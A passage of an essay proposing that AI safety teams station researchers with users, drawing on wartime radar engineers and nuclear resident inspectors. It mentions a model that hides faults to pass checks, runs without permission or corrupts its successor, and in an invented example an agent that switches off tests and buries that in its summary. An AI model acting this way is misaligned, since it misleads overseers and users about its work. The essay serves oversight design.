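Project Vend put researchers among a model's users, but those users were all Anthropic staff. AI companies can also learn from their employees' daily work. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff had to step in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A safety researcher there can walk over to a colleague and ask why he stopped the agent. But these colleagues know far more about AI than most customers do, and may put up with faults that would stop a beginner.

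The closest modern counterparts to the British Branch's staff are probably forward-deployed engineers, whom AI companies post to large customers. They adapt a model to the customer's work and see how people there use it. Their main job is to make the product useful to a paying customer, and contracts may keep them from sharing what they see. There is little public evidence of how often their observations reach safety researchers, or whether anyone asks them to look for safety problems.

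Other placements bring researchers closer to the models than to the users. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has technical staff who test advanced models, and Australia wants its AI Safety Institute to carry out independent assessments. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside the leading AI companies. These evaluators might inspect records and question engineers, and could perhaps have noticed the Medicare breach before August. But an evaluator at a company's headquarters would still be far from the hospitals and offices where people rely on the model.

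Researchers know least about how other organisations use AI. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers left out all business and API customers. Its own study of agents did include the API, but nearly half of the tool calls there were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. If a hospital used an agent to retrieve patients' records, Anthropic might see the request but not whether a nurse checked the result, which a researcher on the ward could find out by asking the nurse.

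## Which lessons of the British Branch hold for AI safety work?

A safety researcher who followed an AI agent's work onto a hospital ward would be working much as the British Branch's engineers did at bomber airfields. Other writers have drawn ideas about AI from wartime science, but mostly from different parts of it. *Industrializing a small field* presents Vannevar Bush's personal recruitment of senior scientists as a model for AI safety funders. The Foundation for American Innovation has proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety, which would sort research into tiers by risk. OVR News' *AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal to control autonomous systems with the mathematics of operations research.

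Two works come closer. *OR, DevOps, and LFI* (Surfing Complexity, 2022), a blog post about running software, starts from the point that the Allies had to operate radar well in the field as well as invent it. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) describes the people who link the developers of military AI with its users as important but often neglected. The branch's engineers were integrators in this sense. But neither work is about a laboratory that posts its own staff with users, so the comparison with AI safety is an inference, and the branch's practice from 1943 is worth copying only if the reason it worked still holds.

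### Builders beside untested systems

The laboratory sent builders out with its crash sets because no two handmade radars were quite alike and hardly anyone else could repair them. Neither reason applies to AI models, because every copy of a model is identical and a researcher in a customer's office cannot open it up and replace a part.

The model's surroundings do vary, though, because organisations give it different files, tools and instructions, and some check its work more closely than others. Someone who helped to train the model may recognise that training rewarded an action that a customer would see only as a mistake. Builders are therefore still useful on site, but for diagnosing problems rather than fixing them. Even then, they often cannot say why a model did something, as a radar engineer could after finding water in a waveguide. They may have to reproduce the problem back at their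 own workplace.

AI companies also have something like crash sets, because they use new models internally before release. The policy writer Leicht noted in September 2026 that OpenAI was already using a better model in-house a week after GPT-6 Astra surprised its first users. The builders and first users of such a model work for the same company, so a safety team could easily post people with those users.

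### How long a posting has to last

The best evidence on this comes from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since 1978. Before that, inspectors travelled from regional offices. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, a 1983 report by Congress's auditors, found that these travelling inspectors spent only about 25 per cent of their time at plants, and spent much of that time reading records instead of watching people work.

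Residents told the auditors that they needed one to two years to know a plant thoroughly. Some said that faults that had looked isolated early in a posting later formed patterns that led them to deeper problems. The auditors did not choose their interviewees at random, but the estimate is believable because American plants had no standard design.

An office that uses coding agents is much simpler than a reactor, so a few months there may be enough, but a few days probably are not. Leicht complains that evaluators invited in by a developer after an incident had only six days to investigate.

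Asking users what happened is quicker than watching them, but less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used Claude, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence.

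### Reports that reach the right people

The branch's director answered to DuBridge, so news of a fault could reach the designers without going through the air force. An outpost at a customer's office needs a similar arrangement and will have to negotiate it, because the customer owns the code and data the researchers see.

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let several outside groups assess its models from within. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the terms. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule covers publication, and it makes sense because people may speak more freely if their remarks stay private. But if a customer had the same power over what an outpost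 could tell its own laboratory, it could block the kind of information the researchers had come for.

A report can reach its intended reader and still have no effect, as a wartime example in *Industrializing a small field* shows. British scientists worked out that an atomic bomb would need a few kilograms of uranium rather than tons. The official in charge of American uranium research locked their report away without telling anyone. The physicist Mark Oliphant eventually flew to the United States and argued the case in person until people paid attention.

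Cambridge, by contrast, sent modification kits when the branch wanted to turn gun-aiming radars into ground stations for Oboe, which it could do because the laboratory controlled the design. A safety team often does not control how its company trains models, so it may be unable to meet an outpost's requests in this way. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators inside AI companies "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. The same is true of an outpost. Before it sends anyone, a safety team should get a promise that it can add to the tests a model must pass before release.

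### Who decides when jobs overlap

John Trump ended the quarrels over radar in Europe by holding posts in the organisations involved. Responsibilities are at least as likely to overlap today. If a coding agent deletes a file it should have kept, the customer's engineers and the developer's safety, security and product teams could all claim the problem, and the agent keeps running while they sort it out.

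Somebody needs the authority to settle such cases, but copying Trump's solution would be risky. He could answer to several organisations because they all wanted the same radars to work in the same war. A person who held posts with both an AI developer and its customer would have to side with one as soon as they disagreed about who was to blame. It would be safer to name one person at each organisation and agree in writing which of them decides what.

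### Failures that look like success

Airmen usually knew when their radar had broken down, but a misaligned model may produce work that looks fine to everyone who sees it, including a researcher working beside the user.

The contrast with radar is weaker than it seems, because radar users also missed some failures. Crews could not see the submarines that a poorly tuned set had missed, and H2X navigators could bomb the wrong place without knowing it. People found those failures by checking results afterwards. Researchers at an outpost can do the same if they check work that users accepted as well as work they complained about. Suppose 2 per cent of accepted tasks contain a hidden fault that a careful check would reveal. By the formula used earlier for radar echoes, a random sample of 149 accepted tasks has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty task. Four people could check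 that many in a week or two.

This would not work against a model that deliberately hid its faults well enough to pass a careful check. To catch such a model, researchers need access to its internal workings and tests designed to detect deception. But one advantage of an outpost is that real work is less likely to look like a test.

### When a company would rather not know

Airmen and radar scientists both wanted to win the war. An AI company's goals may conflict with its safety researchers' work, because the company also wants to sell its product and the researchers may find problems that delay a release.

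The company's interests and the public's overlap when users would notice a fault, because an agent that ruins a customer's files costs its developer money. But users sometimes like a fault, as when the flattering version of ChatGPT did well in OpenAI's user ratings, and then the two interests diverge. An outpost that depended on a customer's goodwill might be slow to complain about something the customer enjoyed.

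AI companies have begun to admit outsiders partly for this reason. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access much like an employee's. It also set conditions for evaluators, such as holding no shares in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto the team's conclusions.

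The first results show that a company can withhold a lot even without a veto. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions, but readers must still take the conclusions largely on trust.

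Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will, which a bank cannot do to a government supervisor. Gyges also quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. In METR's defence, it is funded by donations and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest, but the companies have also given it free use of their models.

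A developer's own outpost would be even less independent. It can help the company learn about its models, but the company shouldn't present the outpost as a check on itself.

### Do limited postings keep inspectors independent?

People who work beside others for years may come to share their views. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has worried about this since it first placed inspectors at power plants, and has mainly responded by limiting how long each inspector stays at one plant.

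| Period | Longest normal stay at one plant |
|---|---|
| Early programme, to 1981 | 3 years |
| 1981 to 1984 | 5 years |
| 1984 to 1988 | No fixed limit |
| From 1988 | 5 years |
| From 1998 | 7 years, at first as a pilot |

The dates come mainly from *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), a paper by the head of the NRC's staff. Money and recruitment drove several of the changes. When the limit rose to five years in 1981, high mortgage rates were making inspectors reluctant to move, and the NRC later estimated that each move would cost a family about $7,700. The seven-year pilot began as a budget cut worth $1.75 million. According to a 2022 NRC summary, the limit is still seven years, each plant has at least two residents, and the agency discourages them from socialising with plant employees.

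Callan wrote that the five-year rule "appears to have contributed" to keeping inspectors objective, but gave no measurement. In April 1994 the average resident inspector had been at the current plant for 1.79 years, and the average senior resident for 2.33 years. If arrivals were spread evenly, the average time served at any moment would be half the average completed stay if all stays were equally long, and more than half if they varied, because inspectors with long stays are more likely to be present at any given moment. The average completed stay was therefore at most about 3.6 years for residents and 4.7 for seniors. Many inspectors must have left well before the five-year limit, which suggests that the limit itself may have made little difference and that its effect would have been hard to measure.

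GAO opposed compulsory rotation, pointing out that the NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem. Canada had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without making them rotate, and its regulator had identified no cases of lost objectivity. However, both regulators were judging their own staff, and an agency that measures objectivity poorly will find few lapses. In one case, the NRC did find that an inspector had compromised his objectivity by accepting free tickets from a utility employee, but he was visiting from a regional office and was not a resident.

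The drawbacks of moving people are better documented. When the NRC began reassigning regional inspectors to plants, 17 per cent of its reactor operations inspectors left within a year, compared with 3.5 per cent the year before. Most of those who left had received notice of a move or had reason to expect one. An inspector can also spend up to two years of a five-year posting learning the plant.

So there is little evidence that rotation works, and reasonable evidence that it is expensive. Cheaper measures may provide some of the same benefits. GAO suggested giving each inspector a new supervisor every three years and sending inspectors to other plants for about two weeks. One resident explained that the NRC expected him to judge whether a plant was clean, which was hard without seeing others. The agency's current manual, NRC (2026), requires residents to spend at least a week a year inspecting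 another site. It also allows about three months for a departing inspector to hand over to the next.

That overlap would be a good time to measure objectivity. The two inspectors could examine the same equipment separately and compare the faults they found. If the newcomer repeatedly found serious faults that the departing inspector had stopped mentioning, the NRC would have evidence for rotation. The agency's figures on postings in NRC (2024) cover why residents leave and how long posts stay empty, but don't measure whether an inspector has grown too friendly with the plant.

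Rotation also cannot protect inspectors from pressure on their agency. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* argues that White House orders in 2025 weakened the NRC's independence. The institute campaigns on the issue, but the point applies to any evaluator whose employer can be pressured.

### Logs instead of people

AI companies have far more records of how people use their systems than radar designers had. They can search millions of conversations, and an AI system can ask users follow-up questions at almost no cost. Sending researchers to work alongside users may look old-fashioned by comparison.

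Searching logs is a better way to find rare failures than watching users work. Four researchers who each watched 15 tasks a day for 20 working days would see only 1,200 tasks, and would probably miss a failure that occurred once in 10,000. A search of the logs could find dozens of examples in an afternoon, if somebody knew what to search for.

Researchers in the users' office are more useful when a failure is common but the evidence isn't in the logs. A log records that a programmer approved a change, but not that the programmer was on the telephone while doing so. Automated interviews can recover some of this, but only if users know what they missed and the questions cover it. Wartime scientists used both statistics and engineers at airfields, and each method revealed problems that the other could not. The same is probably true for AI, but nobody has yet shown it.

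### New models and unreleased ones

A company may replace a model before an outpost understands how people use it. Findings about only that model would then be of little use, but much of what the researchers learn is about the users, such as how many changes they review in an hour or which warnings they ignore, and those habits change more slowly. If an observation leads to a test, the company can also run that test on every later model.

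The objection that customers only see finished products is harder to answer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model inside an AI company might also run without permission or try to corrupt its successor. Researchers stationed at a customer's office would not see any of this.

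A safety team could answer part of the objection by posting some of its people with the company's own engineers, who use new models first. Those people would still be observing only today's models. A more capable system might fail in ways no current user has seen, and field observations cannot replace research on those failures.

### The cost to research

Each researcher at an outpost means one fewer doing that research. The Radiation Laboratory had roughly 7 per cent of its scientists at the branch, which would be about four people in a team of 60.

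The NRC's experience suggests that a team could lose more people than it posts if they go unwillingly. The NRC's annual loss rate rose by 13.5 percentage points when it began moving inspectors. With the same rise, a team of 60 would lose eight more people a year, twice the number posted. This is close to a worst case, because many of the NRC's inspectors had reason to fear a permanent move, while a safety team would post only a few people for a limited time. But the risk is still a strong reason to ask for volunteers.

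Whether the posting is worth even four people depends on what they would otherwise do. A team with more good research ideas than people to pursue them should probably send fewer, while one that designs most of its tests by guessing how people use models has more to gain.

### An illustration: four researchers at an insurance company

The following example is invented, and so are its numbers.

An AI developer has a safety team of 60. It posts four of them, all volunteers who know programming, to the four offices of an insurance company whose programmers use the developer's coding agents. Organizations don't always match people to sites this way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes a new inspector who had 30 years' experience with one type of reactor but was trained by the NRC for another. The insurer agrees that the researchers may report any failure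 to the safety team, as long as they leave out customers' data. The researchers promise not to give managers notes about individual programmers, and anyone may refuse to be watched.

A programmer asks the agent to speed up a program that calculates refunds. The agent rewrites it and runs the program's 212 automatic tests. Nine of them need a database that the agent can't reach, so it switches them off. It begins its summary by stating that all 203 active tests pass, and mentions the other nine in the eleventh line. The programmer has 30 summaries to get through before lunch, so he or she reads two lines of this one and approves the change.

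When the researcher at the next desk asks what the agent tested, the programmer says it tested everything. They scroll down together and find the nine missing tests.

This would probably not have shown up in the logs. The summary was accurate, so an AI judge looking for false statements would have passed it. The programmer had no complaint, and nothing had broken yet.

The researcher then checks whether the case is a fluke. In a random sample of 150 approved changes, 12 have an important warning below the second line, and the programmers who approved nine of these did not know about the warning. The insurer's engineers respond within two days by displaying the number of switched-off tests beside the "approve" button. This is the sort of field modification the branch made to radars, and it helps only this insurer.

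Meanwhile the researcher calls the safety team and sends a reconstructed version of the task without the insurer's code. The team finds that its existing evaluation asks only whether a summary mentions an omission anywhere. It writes a new one with 300 tasks in which the agent cannot complete some check, and 300 in which nothing goes wrong. A reader sees the first two lines of each summary and has to decide whether the agent skipped anything. The score is

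*u* = *h* − *f*,

where *h* is the share of real omissions that the reader notices and *f* is the share of clean tasks in which the reader wrongly suspects one. The second term matters because the agent could otherwise do well by opening every summary with a warning. If it did that, *h* and *f* would both be 1 and *u* would be 0. Suppose the current model mentions 96 per cent of omissions somewhere but scores only 0.35 on the new test.

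A named manager at the developer decides what to do. She adds the evaluation to those that every new model must pass, and asks the training team to reward summaries that put omissions first. The team keeps a third of the tasks out of training to check whether the model has learned the general lesson or just the training examples. When the new model arrives, the researcher asks the same programmers again what the agent tested. If they still do not know, the evaluation does not capture something about how they read.

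### How to test the outpost

The insurer example is invented, so its good outcome is not evidence that outposts work. To test whether real outposts are worthwhile, a developer could stagger the postings. In the insurer's case, a researcher would arrive at one more office every three months, in random order, and the safety team would search the logs from all four offices throughout.

| Office | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
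|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Logs only | Logs and researcher | Logs and researcher | Logs and researcher | Logs and researcher |
| B | Logs only | Logs only | Logs and researcher | Logs and researcher | Logs and researcher |
| C | Logs only | Logs only | Logs only | Logs and researcher | Logs and researcher |
| D | Logs only | Logs only | Logs only | Logs only | Logs and researcher |

If the postings are staggered, the team can compare offices with and without a researcher in the same months. A new model would reach all of those offices at once, whereas in a simple before-and-after comparison its effects could be mistaken for the researcher's.

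The people who search the logs should not see the researchers' notes, because they would then know where to look, and the logs would get credit for the outpost's discoveries. The researchers must still report dangerous faults immediately. To keep the comparison fair, the log team can later search the stored records from the same weeks without knowing what the outpost found. A separate panel then judges how serious each failure is, also without knowing who found it.

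For every failure, the team would record the date it first occurred, the date each group found it, and the date a changed tool, evaluation or model came into use. The number of failures alone would be a poor measure, because an office with a researcher will report more failures even if its agents behave no worse.

The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of what both groups missed. If the outpost finds *n*₁ failures, the log search finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the total is approximately

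*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

With 30 failures from the outpost, 40 from the logs and 12 on both lists, *N* is 100. The two groups together found 58, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The formula assumes that a failure found by one group is no more likely than any other to be found by the second group. Conspicuous failures probably violate this assumption because both groups notice them, which would make the true total higher than 100.

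Four offices are barely enough for a statistical test. They can receive their researchers in 24 orders, so even if the actual order fits the results better than any other, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 24, or 4.2 per cent, just under the usual 5 per cent limit. With eight offices, and two of them receiving researchers at a time, there are 2,520 possible orders, so a convincing trial would probably need several organisations.

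The developer should decide in advance what result would end the experiment. If the log search finds nearly all the serious failures within a few days of the outpost finding them, and the company fixes them just as fast, the four researchers should return home. If the outpost keeps finding serious failures weeks earlier, or finds ones that can't be found in the logs, the safety team has reason to keep it and perhaps open another.
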